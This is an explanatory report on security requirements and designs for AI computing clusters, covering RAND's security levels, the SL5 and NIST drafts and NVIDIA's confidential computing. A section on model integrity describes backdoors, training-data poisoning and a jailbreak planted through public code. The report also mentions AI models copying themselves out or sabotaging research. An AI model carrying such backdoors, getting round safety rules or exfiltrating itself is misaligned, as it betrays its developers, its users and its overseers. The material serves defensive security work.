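# Confidentiality, integrity and availability in AI computing hardware: requirements, designs and evidence

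## What an AI cluster has to protect, and from whom

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the three standard requirements of information security. An AI cluster is a large group of linked servers on which a company trains AI models or runs them for users. Confidentiality here means that only authorised parties can read the model's weights, the data, the code and the keys. Integrity means that neither an attacker nor a fault alters the weights, code, firmware or results. Availability means that authorised users can use the machines and data when they need them.

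A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its owner's permission. The weights of a leading model result from investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

US federal law defines confidentiality, integrity and availability. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) describes integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information", as Dover quotes the statute in *FISMA*. Because this definition of integrity covers destruction, an intruder who deletes the only copy of a model violates both integrity and availability.

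### The parts of the machine

Every server has a host, which consists of the CPU, the operating system and the management software. The host prepares data and issues instructions. Accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), do most of the computation. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the accelerator holds the weights during computation.

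*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two layers of wiring. An interconnect such as NVLink joins the accelerators within a rack, and a network such as InfiniBand joins servers in different racks. Each server connects to the wider network through a network card, which can often copy data into another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. Storage systems hold the training data, the finished models and the logs.

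A cluster also has to protect each server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. Technicians use it to restart a machine, change how it boots and install firmware, even when the main operating system is not working. Firmware is the low-level software inside a device, and malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, explains that firmware implements all the other protections, so whoever can change it can switch them off. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a BMC flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to *A Historic First* by Eclypsium, the firm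 that discovered it.

### Where weights and data lie unencrypted

A model's weights can stay encrypted on disk. To load them in an ordinary deployment, the host decrypts them in its own memory and copies them into the accelerator's HBM over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on devices. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, more than one accelerator's HBM holds, so the operator's software splits a large model across several accelerators.

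The user's device then encrypts a question and sends it to a gateway at the edge of the data centre, which routes it to a server. In a conventional service, the question is decrypted before it reaches the model and sits in host memory in readable form. Without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider can read anything there, as Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges. The host passes the question to the accelerators, which combine it with the weights layer by layer. They store intermediate results for the text so far (the key-value cache) in HBM and exchange partial results over the interconnect. The answer returns through host memory and the gateway, often leaving a copy in a log.

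AI hardware normally computes on unencrypted inputs and weights and produces unencrypted outputs. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) rules it out as too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. The practical aim is therefore to shrink the part of the system where these values are unencrypted and to keep everyone out of it.

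A training step exposes more. The host reads a batch of training data from storage and copies it to the accelerators, which compute predictions and then gradients, the values used to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Each accelerator usually processes only its share of the batch, so before updating the weights, the accelerators exchange and sum their gradients over the interconnect inside a rack and the network between racks. The weights, training data and gradients are all unencrypted in HBM, and the gradients also travel between accelerators unencrypted unless the operator has link encryption running. The software also periodically writes a checkpoint to storage, containing a copy of the weights and whatever else training needs to resume from that point.

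### The three requirements applied to five assets

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that general security standards do not treat weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data in their own right. The definitions of confidentiality, integrity and availability apply to a cluster's main assets as follows.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
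|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No unauthorised party can copy them | They stay as the owner approved them | Accelerators can load them when requests arrive |
| User data | Only authorised parties can read prompts and answers | Nobody changes a prompt or an answer on the way | The user gets an answer in time |
| Code and firmware | Outsiders cannot read secret methods or signing keys | Machines run only approved versions | A working version is at hand after a bad update |
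| Checkpoints | Same as for weights, since a checkpoint contains them | No altered checkpoint enters later training | A recent one exists when a run has to restart |
| Computing time | Others cannot infer what a job is doing | The right job runs, and its results are correct | Accelerators are working when the job is due |

Some cells matter more than others. Owners often want the code that handles decrypted weights to be open so that the other parties can audit it, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that this code contains no secrets. Confidentiality does matter for computing time, because a GPU's performance counters, which programmers use to tune their software, can reveal how a job behaves. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a protected mode that disables the counters for this reason.

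Guo and Tomlinson give an example of how each requirement can fail. If software does not clear a GPU's memory properly after a job, the next customer on the same chip may find remnants of the previous customer's data, which is a loss of confidentiality. A defective chip that passed factory testing may return a wrong product from a multiplication without raising an error. This is silent data corruption, an integrity failure that can happen without an attack. Availability is lost when the failure of one server sets off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks.

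### Owner, user and operator

A typical request involves three parties: the company that owns the model, the user who supplies the data, and the operator who runs the servers. One company can fill two or all three of these roles. When the parties are separate, the owner wants to hide the weights from the user and the operator, and the user wants to hide prompts and answers from the owner and the operator. The operator wants to assure both that it cannot see this information, and it also worries that a customer's software may contain code that attacks the host. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* calls this a three-way trust dilemma. NVIDIA sells hardware as the solution, so its admissions about what the hardware leaves unprotected are more credible than its description of the benefits.

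Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which assigns responsibilities for such a deployment, the operator should have no access to unencrypted weights or to the memory of a running job. But everyone still depends on the operator for availability. Encryption cannot stop the operator from cutting the power, blocking the network or declining to start the job.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may also want to prevent its own staff from directly accessing the weights, from the start of training.

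### Where harm comes from

A threat model is a description of which attackers, and which kinds of access, a design is meant to withstand. A security claim without one is nearly meaningless, because the plausible attackers of an AI cluster differ so much in what they can access.

The least privileged attacker is another tenant, a customer who rents time on the same hardware. A tenant might break out of its virtual machine, the software partition meant to contain it. It might also use a side channel, inferring secrets from indirect traces such as timing or power use, or use so much of the shared resources that other tenants slow down. A dishonest administrator has much more access, with legitimate control of the host and its disks, and perhaps of the BMC. Anyone who steals an administrator's password gains the same access.

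Engineers routinely connect analysers between a host and a device to debug new chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that an attacker with physical access could use the same equipment to record a customer's data as it crosses the connector. Their design covers basic physical attacks like this one but leaves sophisticated ones out of scope. Discarded equipment may also yield data or weights, so RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends tracking and destroying decommissioned hardware.

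A supplier can tamper with a cluster's parts before the cluster is built. IAPS mentions tampering with cables, cooling and power systems as well as computing hardware. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who modifies a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection on it.

A state can combine all these routes. Thiergart and colleagues consider an adversary equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They also count AI models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage research as insiders, though their first draft has no measures specific to that case.

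Hardware faults belong on the same list. They occur at random, whereas an attacker chooses the bit whose change does the most harm, and this difference affects how defences are designed.

### The basic tools

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, but it does not by itself prevent changes to the data. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that tampering with encrypted traffic can introduce unnoticed errors. NVIDIA's GPUs therefore attach a tag to each message, computed from the encrypted message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag, and decryption fails if the two tags do not match.

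A digital signature allows a similar check between parties that share no secret. A manufacturer signs firmware with a private key, and any device with the matching public key can confirm that the manufacturer signed exactly those bytes. When the device powers on, something trustworthy has to perform the first such check. This is the root of trust, a small hardware component that holds the device's identity keys. It checks the first code to run, that code checks the next piece, and so on.

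Attestation lets a remote party check which software a device has loaded. As the device starts, it computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, signs the fingerprints with a key that only it holds, and sends them in a report. A model owner can compare the report with a list of approved versions and release the key that decrypts the weights only if they match. Attestation will not reveal flaws in approved software.

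A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region isolated by hardware so that the host's administrator and software cannot read or alter it. Confidential computing means processing data inside a TEE. The data must be readable there for the arithmetic, so the protection depends on the isolation and on the code inside. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold, and designers try to keep it small.

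Error-correcting code (ECC) protects memory against accidental bit flips. Memory stores a few extra bits with each block of data, and when a bit flips, the mismatch shows which one to repair. Common versions correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. ECC uses no secret, so an attacker who can rewrite both the data and the extra bits can pass the check. It also doesn't catch arithmetic errors. If a faulty circuit computes 7 × 8 as 57, memory stores 57 with extra bits that match it, so the check passes.

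### When protecting secrets costs service

The requirements can conflict. For example, an accelerator in a sealed enclosure can erase its keys when a sensor detects tampering (zeroization). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one option, which is to delete the key that the GPU needs to boot. This stops a thief who opens the enclosure from using the chip, but a false alarm would also disable it for the operator.

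Even rare false alarms add up in a large cluster. If each of 10,000 accelerators had one false alarm in ten years, a rate assumed purely for illustration, the cluster would lose about 1,000 accelerators a year, or nearly three a day, and a training run that needs all of them would stop each time. An attacker who cannot extract a key could also sabotage the cluster by triggering the sensors on purpose. Spare machines and frequent checkpoints reduce the loss, but the operator then needs a second copy of any key that protects stored data, and must protect that copy as well.

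Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to choose its tamper response based on its threat model. They also list an unresolved problem, which is how to provide backups for network encryptors that fail closed (stop all traffic when they malfunction, rather than let it through unprotected).

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether real hardware meets the three requirements. Requirement documents set out what a cluster should do but do not show that any cluster does it. Design papers and specifications explain how a mechanism works if built correctly. Calculations, such as how long it would take to send stolen weights over a low-bandwidth link, are only as good as their assumptions. Benchmarks measure how much protection slows particular machines. An attack experiment can show that a defence fails against someone with a given kind of access, but a failed attack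 is much weaker evidence that the defence works. Fleet records count the faults that operators found across large numbers of machines. Incident reports cover only what somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Expert reviews offer informed judgement where measurements are missing.

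## What published standards require

Most data centres already follow general security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the common ones with the needs of a training cluster that one company owns and uses. The comparison included SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. Many of these controls still apply, but they were not designed for AI training. For example, they rely on a security team inspecting traffic as it enters and leaves the data centre. In a training cluster, the heaviest traffic runs between accelerators, where there is no inspection point.

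Several groups have written requirements specifically for AI systems. Their documents are good evidence of what informed people think a cluster needs, but not good evidence that a cluster meeting those requirements would stop the attacker they were written to guard against.

### RAND's five levels

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the best-known scale of security levels. They defined five classes of attacker by skill, time and money, and matched each with a level that should stop it.

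| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state-level hacking institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million |
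| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. The strongest attackers also have things that money cannot quickly buy, such as network access that an intelligence service has built up over decades.

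The 2024 report also recommends protections for each level. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes these protections as preliminary and says they only roughly achieve their levels. A company that claims a level is therefore relying on expert judgement about what would stop an attacker at that level. Thiergart and colleagues define even the highest level, SL5, only as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states.

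Some policies already set SL3 as a minimum. *Safety and Security Framework*, from the AI evaluator METR, requires a developer that goes ahead with a model to meet at least the SL3 goals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at about this level, which is not meant to stop attackers with more resources than crime syndicates and insiders.

The original levels concern the theft of weights. A company could keep its weights safe and still lose the techniques that produced them, so RAND later defined five parallel levels for protecting these techniques, which it calls algorithmic insights. They are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also widens the aim of SL5, proposing a national programme to protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage as well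 as theft.

### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project that brings together AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and government specialists. It published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues start from the attacker in the last row of the table. They write mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, because they expect states to want a system that can do this research, or to want to stop a rival from having one.

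The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years, so the first version covers only items that companies must plan long in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the default path, automated AI research will arrive before SL5 does.

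The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. Many controls in that catalogue have blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills them in for a particular use. For instance, one control calls for diverse technologies in whichever components the organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues choose the encryptors on links between sites and require at least two in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

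The network has no connection to the outside world. It can span several sites, but each weight enclave stays within one facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. Only tested and signed code runs inside an enclave, so researchers cannot open an interactive coding session there. Experiments written by AI models run elsewhere on the network, in confined machines. Hardware also caps how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large for the cap must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may rule out training one model across several sites. They suggest, speculatively, that sites could exchange gradients once a day by physical delivery.

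The building rules adapt Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Every machine with a network path to protected information must be in a Red Zone, an enclosure with continuous walls, floor and ceiling. Entrances have two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow an authorised person in. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside. After an alarm, guards must respond within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, and within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers.

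Computers also give off radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. The draft therefore requires shielding around the whole Red Zone and around each rack that processes the protected models. The rack shielding must weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of their power.

Some of these requirements cannot currently be met. All data from outside must be screened for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, yet Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available defences are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Commercial accelerators also fall short of the draft's requirements for chips. The draft allows a company's own security chief to certify its buildings, which a government body would normally do. It lists as open questions whether self-certification gives any real assurance and whether a private employer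 can vet its staff well enough without government help.

The contributors know the subject well. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. But the draft does not independently confirm RAND's scale, because the task force adopted RAND's top attacker as given and people from Irregular contributed to both documents.

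### NIST's analysis

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, analyzes threats and suggests remedies as groundwork for later guidelines. NIST published it on 27 July 2026 and invited comments until 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that earlier NIST publications have become conditions of federal contracts, and that this one may too once it is final.

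The analysis divides a data centre into four zones:

- The access zone faces the outside world. It contains the gateway for users' requests and dedicated machines that move large datasets in and out.
- The management zone is where administrators configure and monitor everything else, partly through the baseboard management controllers.
- The computing zone holds the accelerators and the fast networks between them.
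- The storage zone holds training data and models.

Some of the threats in the draft bypass hardware protection. In a distillation attack, an attacker sends a model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. The attacker gains much of the original model's ability without accessing its weights, so isolating the memory that holds them does not help. Training across several data centres creates a more conventional confidentiality risk, since an attacker can try to intercept traffic on the long-distance links.

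Integrity can fail long before a job starts. In December 2022, attackers planted a malicious package called torchtriton among the dependencies of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. Other attackers poison public datasets or ready-made models. Attackers can also alter the firmware that starts a server. Guo and Tomlinson consider this feasible for someone who rents a whole server or has already taken over its management controller.

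Threats to availability include requests written to consume as much computation as possible and attacks that delay a data stream that a model needs for continuous training. Accidents matter at least as much, because hardware in the largest clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend familiar defenses against ordinary attacks. One is zero trust, which means continuously checking every user, device and program, even inside the network. They also recommend hardware roots of trust to protect against firmware attacks, confidential computing to protect against operators and intruders, and human approval before a model goes into service.

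Their advice on faults is more specific to AI. Suppose a training run saves a checkpoint every hour, and a server fails 50 minutes after the last one. Restarting from the checkpoint repeats 50 minutes of work on every machine. With dynamic replay, the surviving servers recompute only the failed server's part of the current step, then continue.

Two of the recommendations conflict. Guo and Tomlinson would log users' questions and the model's answers to detect distillation, but confidential computing is supposed to hide both from the operator. An operator could reconcile the two by running the detection inside the protected environment and encrypting the logs so that only the model's owner can read them, but users would then have to trust the owner with their questions. The draft does not analyze this tradeoff.

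It also leaves out buildings, staff, supply chains, power and cooling, most of which NIST plans to cover in related work. The SL5 draft is strongest on buildings, staff and suppliers, so the two documents largely complement each other.

### ETSI's specification

Both American documents are still drafts. ETSI, a European standards body based in France, has published a more general specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026). In its announcement, ETSI (2026) presents the specification as a baseline for the platforms on which companies train and run models. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, it covers the platform's components, interfaces and security functions, and applies to edge computing (smaller machines close to users) as well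 as data centres.

A baseline of this kind meets a different need from SL5, since many operators could adopt it but few will ever build a Red Zone. IAPS, which drew on input from 21 security experts, recommends developing a standard for AI data centres in phases, also starting with a baseline of current best practice. The SL5 Task Force started with the hardest requirements, reasoning that they take longest to prepare. Both approaches are reasonable, but a company that waits for the baseline to rise gradually would probably miss the 2028/2029 target, given how long new chips and buildings take.

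### The case for separate integrity levels

RAND's scale ranks protection against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that no equivalent framework defines levels of protection against tampering. They want NIST to develop voluntary frameworks for protecting AI systems throughout development and use.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage, which makes the model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The simplest subversion is a political slant, which ordinary testing can often reveal. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The most extreme case is a model with a secret loyalty, which would pursue the attacker's goals in many situations without any trigger. They think current models aren't capable of this, but later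 ones may be.

Integrity needs its own scale because an attacker's resources predict success at tampering less well than success at theft. One person with a public website can poison a model, whereas stealing weights from a well-guarded cluster takes a team with a route into it. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and the text gave users a way around the model's safety rules. He needed no access to the developer's systems, and an air gap would not have stopped him because developers bring public data inside on purpose.

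Filtering poisoned text out of training data is difficult. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), were enough to plant a backdoor. They calculate that if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would need a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, to get the same amount through. A very large model might train on 100 trillion tokens, so the poison would still be only 0.00029% of the total. However, the experiment covered models of up to 13 billion parameters, while the calculation assumes one with 5 trillion. If larger models need more poisoned examples, the attacker would need more than 287 million tokens.

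Banerjee and Aarne's proposals for the cluster itself are more practical. Once a model is finished, its owner can compute a fingerprint of the approved weights and regularly check that the servers are running exactly those weights. This doesn't work during training, because the weights change at every step. A complete record of every step would let an auditor trace a change afterwards, but it would need an enormous amount of storage. If training were exactly repeatable, an auditor could instead rerun part of it and compare the results, but making it so is still a research problem.

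Fingerprint checks also can't detect a backdoor that came from poisoned training data, because the approved weights already contain it. An integrity scale would therefore have to grade separately how well a developer prevents changes to a model and how well the developer can tell whether the model was sound to begin with. Hardware helps mainly with preventing changes.

### Comparing the documents

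The table sets out the main measures in the documents that make specific recommendations.

| Document | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo and colleagues | Five levels of protection against theft of weights | No separate levels | No separate levels |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Air gap, weight enclaves, shielded buildings, vetted staff | Signed code, verified start-up, screening of outside data | A stated objective, with some controls on supplier diversity |
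| Guo and Tomlinson | Zero trust, confidential computing, monitored gateways | Roots of trust, version records, human approval of new models | Spare hardware, checkpoints, replay of lost work |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Strict access to checkpoints and management networks | Protection of checkpoints against changes, vetting of firmware suppliers | Plans for long recoveries |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Secrecy of data filters, so that attackers cannot design around them | Fingerprints, joint approval of changes, audits of data and models | Left to market incentives |

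The availability column has the least content. The SL5 draft lists availability among its objectives, and its 43 controls come from ten of the twenty families in SP 800-53, but none come from contingency planning, the family that covers backups, alternative sites and recovery.

This is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because the first version is deliberately partial. It also has no controls from the incident response, auditing or maintenance families. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's rules for cloud companies that handle secret information. Those rules incorporate FedRAMP High, a federal baseline that includes contingency planning. The full standard may not inherit every control, though, because *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online list of controls, describes SL5 as starting from Impact Level 6 but making different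 selections from it.

Even with full inheritance, ordinary recovery plans would not fit the SL5 design. A typical plan calls for a second site that can take over, which for a weight enclave means another shielded building full of accelerators. That building would take years to prepare, so it belongs in a draft about long lead times. The two enclaves could not share a network link, so copies of the weights too large for the outbound cap would have to travel on disks. If a courier made the trip once a day, losing the first building could erase up to a day of training, plus any done while the latest disks were in transit.

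Everyday repairs would also slow down. Hardware in a large cluster fails daily or hourly, so technicians constantly need access. In a Red Zone, someone from the highest of five vetting tiers must escort a supplier's technician for the whole visit. Engineers must test and sign a software fix before applying it inside the enclave. An attacker must defeat both of the paired encryptors to read the traffic, but the link goes down if either fails. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the link works about 99.8% of the time, with roughly twice the downtime than with a single encryptor.

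Banerjee and Aarne argue that the market already takes care of availability, since every outage costs a company revenue and annoys its customers. That is convincing for routine failures, but less so for sabotage by a state, which is rare enough that a company may never recover the cost of preparing for it. Thiergart and colleagues list stopping a rival's progress among the motives of the attackers they plan for, and such an attacker can succeed without stealing anything. Yet their building rules let a company prepare for theft alone and make protection against sabotage optional.

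The more recent *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) also emphasizes confidentiality and integrity. To ensure both, it proposes SL5 facilities for running finished models, with strict partitions, links that physically carry data in only one direction, and mathematical proofs about the design. RAND recommends the facilities for national security and emergency response, but emergency services also need their models to stay online.

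## How commercial confidential computing protects an accelerator

Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing as a defence against operators and intruders, and cloud customers can already rent it. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* (2026), experts ranked its adoption fourth in importance among AI security measures. Jain, Go and Mahajan write in *CLOAKLM* (2026) that most AI inference still runs without it.

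NVIDIA sold the first GPUs with confidential computing, starting with its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), but has published little about how they work internally. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, based on their study of an H100 server. They added monitoring code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Some of their account is informed guesswork, particularly about what happens inside the chip.

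### From power-on to a working model

A GPU cannot provide this protection alone, because the software that controls it runs on the CPU. The CPU must therefore hide that software from the host. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this with a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the machine's memory with a key used only for that machine, and the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) never receives the key. On the GPU, confidential mode makes most of the memory a protected region. The PCIe connection between the two chips is outside both protected areas, and the design assumes that an attacker controls it.

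The GPU starts up by booting several small processors in turn. A separate security chip, where the board has one, and the GPU's own permanent boot code both check the first processor's firmware. The first processor then checks the firmware of the second, which manages the GPU. The second processor starts a third, SEC2, which does much of the security work. All of this firmware needs NVIDIA's signature, so the GPU will not run an altered version even if an administrator installs it.

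NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, then opens an encrypted session with the GPU using the standard SPDM protocol. The two sides agree on a master secret and derive all their other keys from it. On an H100 they derive 44 keys, with separate keys for different engines, directions and privilege levels.

Confidential mode also blocks host administrators from reading the GPU's control registers and memory directly over PCIe, which they can normally do. Gu and colleagues tested this with about 4.2 million reads covering the H100's entire 16 MB register window. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what those 1,042 locations contain, so outsiders cannot tell whether they matter.

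Next, both chips have to prove their state to someone else. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Intel. A protected module on the CPU records fingerprints of the virtual machine as it starts. When the virtual machine asks for a report, an Intel enclave signs it, and the recipient checks the signature against Intel's certificates.

A verifier inside the virtual machine then checks the GPU. It sends a random number that the GPU must include in its signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. At each boot, the GPU derives the signing key from a secret fused into the chip at the factory and the fingerprints of its firmware. The permanent device key certifies the signing key, and a chain of five certificates leads from there to NVIDIA.

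The verifier checks the certificate chain against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a fake one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then downloads a signed list of expected fingerprints for that driver and firmware version and compares them with the 64 records in the report. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state.

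Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the GPU releases its session keys only after these checks. Gu and colleagues found that on the H100 the encrypted session begins earlier, before the GPU's main management firmware has loaded. An encrypted session therefore doesn't show that the GPU at the other end is genuine, and the owner should send nothing secret until attestation has succeeded.

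In the arrangement described in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the virtual machine receives the model's decryption key last, and only after a remote service has checked the evidence from both chips together. This typically happens once, at startup. The check also makes availability depend on the attestation services, since a cluster that cannot reach them may be unable to start new confidential machines, even if all its accelerators work.

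### Moving data, computing and cleaning up

Because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights again with a session key and puts them in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both chips can reach. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the weights, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into the protected region. Prompts take the same route, and answers take it in reverse. Each channel also keeps a counter that changes with every message, so the GPU rejects a message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

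Gu and colleagues found that the staging buffers still expose message headers and queue positions, and that the timing of some transfers depends on their size. A hostile host could use this information to infer what the GPU is doing. It might also be able to reorder, repeat or drop some management commands, although it could not read or forge their contents.

They could not fully check the path that carries the weights and prompts, because that code is part of CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source software for programming GPUs. They did see CUDA collect the right keys and call encryption functions. This is good evidence that CUDA encrypts data, but it does not show that CUDA encrypts everything it should.

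Once the data is in the protected region, the GPU computes on it unencrypted. When a program frees memory, the driver sends signed commands to SEC2, which overwrites the memory with zeros. A reset also deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before anything outside can access it again. This deals with the problem Guo and Tomlinson raise, that one customer could find data left behind by another. However, the signal reporting a finished wipe is unprotected, so the host could tamper with it.

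### Readable weights in HBM

On NVIDIA's Hopper generation and its successor, Blackwell, confidential mode controls who can read HBM but does not encrypt its contents. Jain and colleagues judge that encrypting the weights there would slow the GPU too much, because it reads them for every step of its work. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) also describes the memory as firewalled, with no encryption of data moving between it and the GPU's processors.

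Asad and Grunseid, by contrast, write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. They studied speed and took the security properties as given, so the other accounts are more reliable on this point.

The HBM holds the weights in readable form, which matters only if an attacker gets past the access controls. Gu and colleagues expect that opening the GPU's package to probe the HBM would probably destroy the chip. That is a bigger obstacle for a thief with one stolen GPU than for a state that can afford to ruin dozens while it perfects a technique. A firmware flaw would be worse, because an attacker could use it to bypass the access controls and read the weights without opening the package.

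### From Hopper to Blackwell and Rubin

Large models need several GPUs, but the first confidential computing software for Hopper supported only one per virtual machine. NVIDIA then added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one customer's virtual machine a whole server, with eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. But traffic between the GPUs travels over NVLink unencrypted, because encrypting it on Hopper would have been too slow. The protection therefore holds only if no attacker can tap the links inside the server.

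Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware built into NVLink. According to replies in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, it runs at close to the full speed of the link. Software support came later than the chips, and one user eventually confirmed a working system with eight B200 GPUs.

| Mode | What one customer gets | Links between GPUs |
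|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | One GPU | Not available |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | A whole server of eight GPUs | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU | 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs of a shared server | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Protection across a rack of 72 GPUs | Encrypted |

With encrypted links, several customers can share one server. The server's management software gives each customer its own partition of the switched network. Yin and Wang tried this on a server with eight B300 GPUs. They ran two customers side by side with two GPUs each, and each customer could see only its own pair. They also started two customers with four GPUs each at the same time, but stopped before running a workload on all eight GPUs together.

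Sharing the network creates a gap in attestation. A customer can verify its virtual machine, its GPUs and the apparent health of its links, but not Fabric Manager, the host software that set up the partition, or the routing tables that direct its traffic through the switches. Link encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable, so the gap probably threatens availability more than confidentiality. Customers with several GPUs must still trust Fabric Manager, unlike those with only one.

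Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a second way to attach a GPU, which was supposed to eliminate the staging buffers too. The GPU reads the virtual machine's private memory directly. Two standards make this possible. TDISP governs how a virtual machine checks a device and admits it to the trusted environment, and IDE encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the scheme.

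Neither Hopper nor Blackwell used direct access as of NVIDIA's 590 driver. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, and Yin and Wang still described direct access as future work in May. A buyer should ask which mode the installed software uses, because the chip's specifications do not show this. The staging buffers also cause much of the slowdown in confidential mode.

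The newest generation on sale is Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA says is in full production. Its NVL72 system combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus across them, including all the NVLink connections. NVIDIA makes both the CPUs and the GPUs, so customers depend on one company for the attestation of both. With Hopper and Blackwell, the CPU's attestation usually depends on Intel or AMD and the GPU's on NVIDIA. These descriptions of Vera Rubin come from the supplier, and the product has not had the kind of outside examination that the H100 has had.

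### AMD, Google and AWS

AMD mainly supplies the CPUs for these systems. Its version of direct device access, SEV-TIO, keeps a protected table of which devices each virtual machine has accepted. Google rents out confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs and has built a separate service on its own TPUs.

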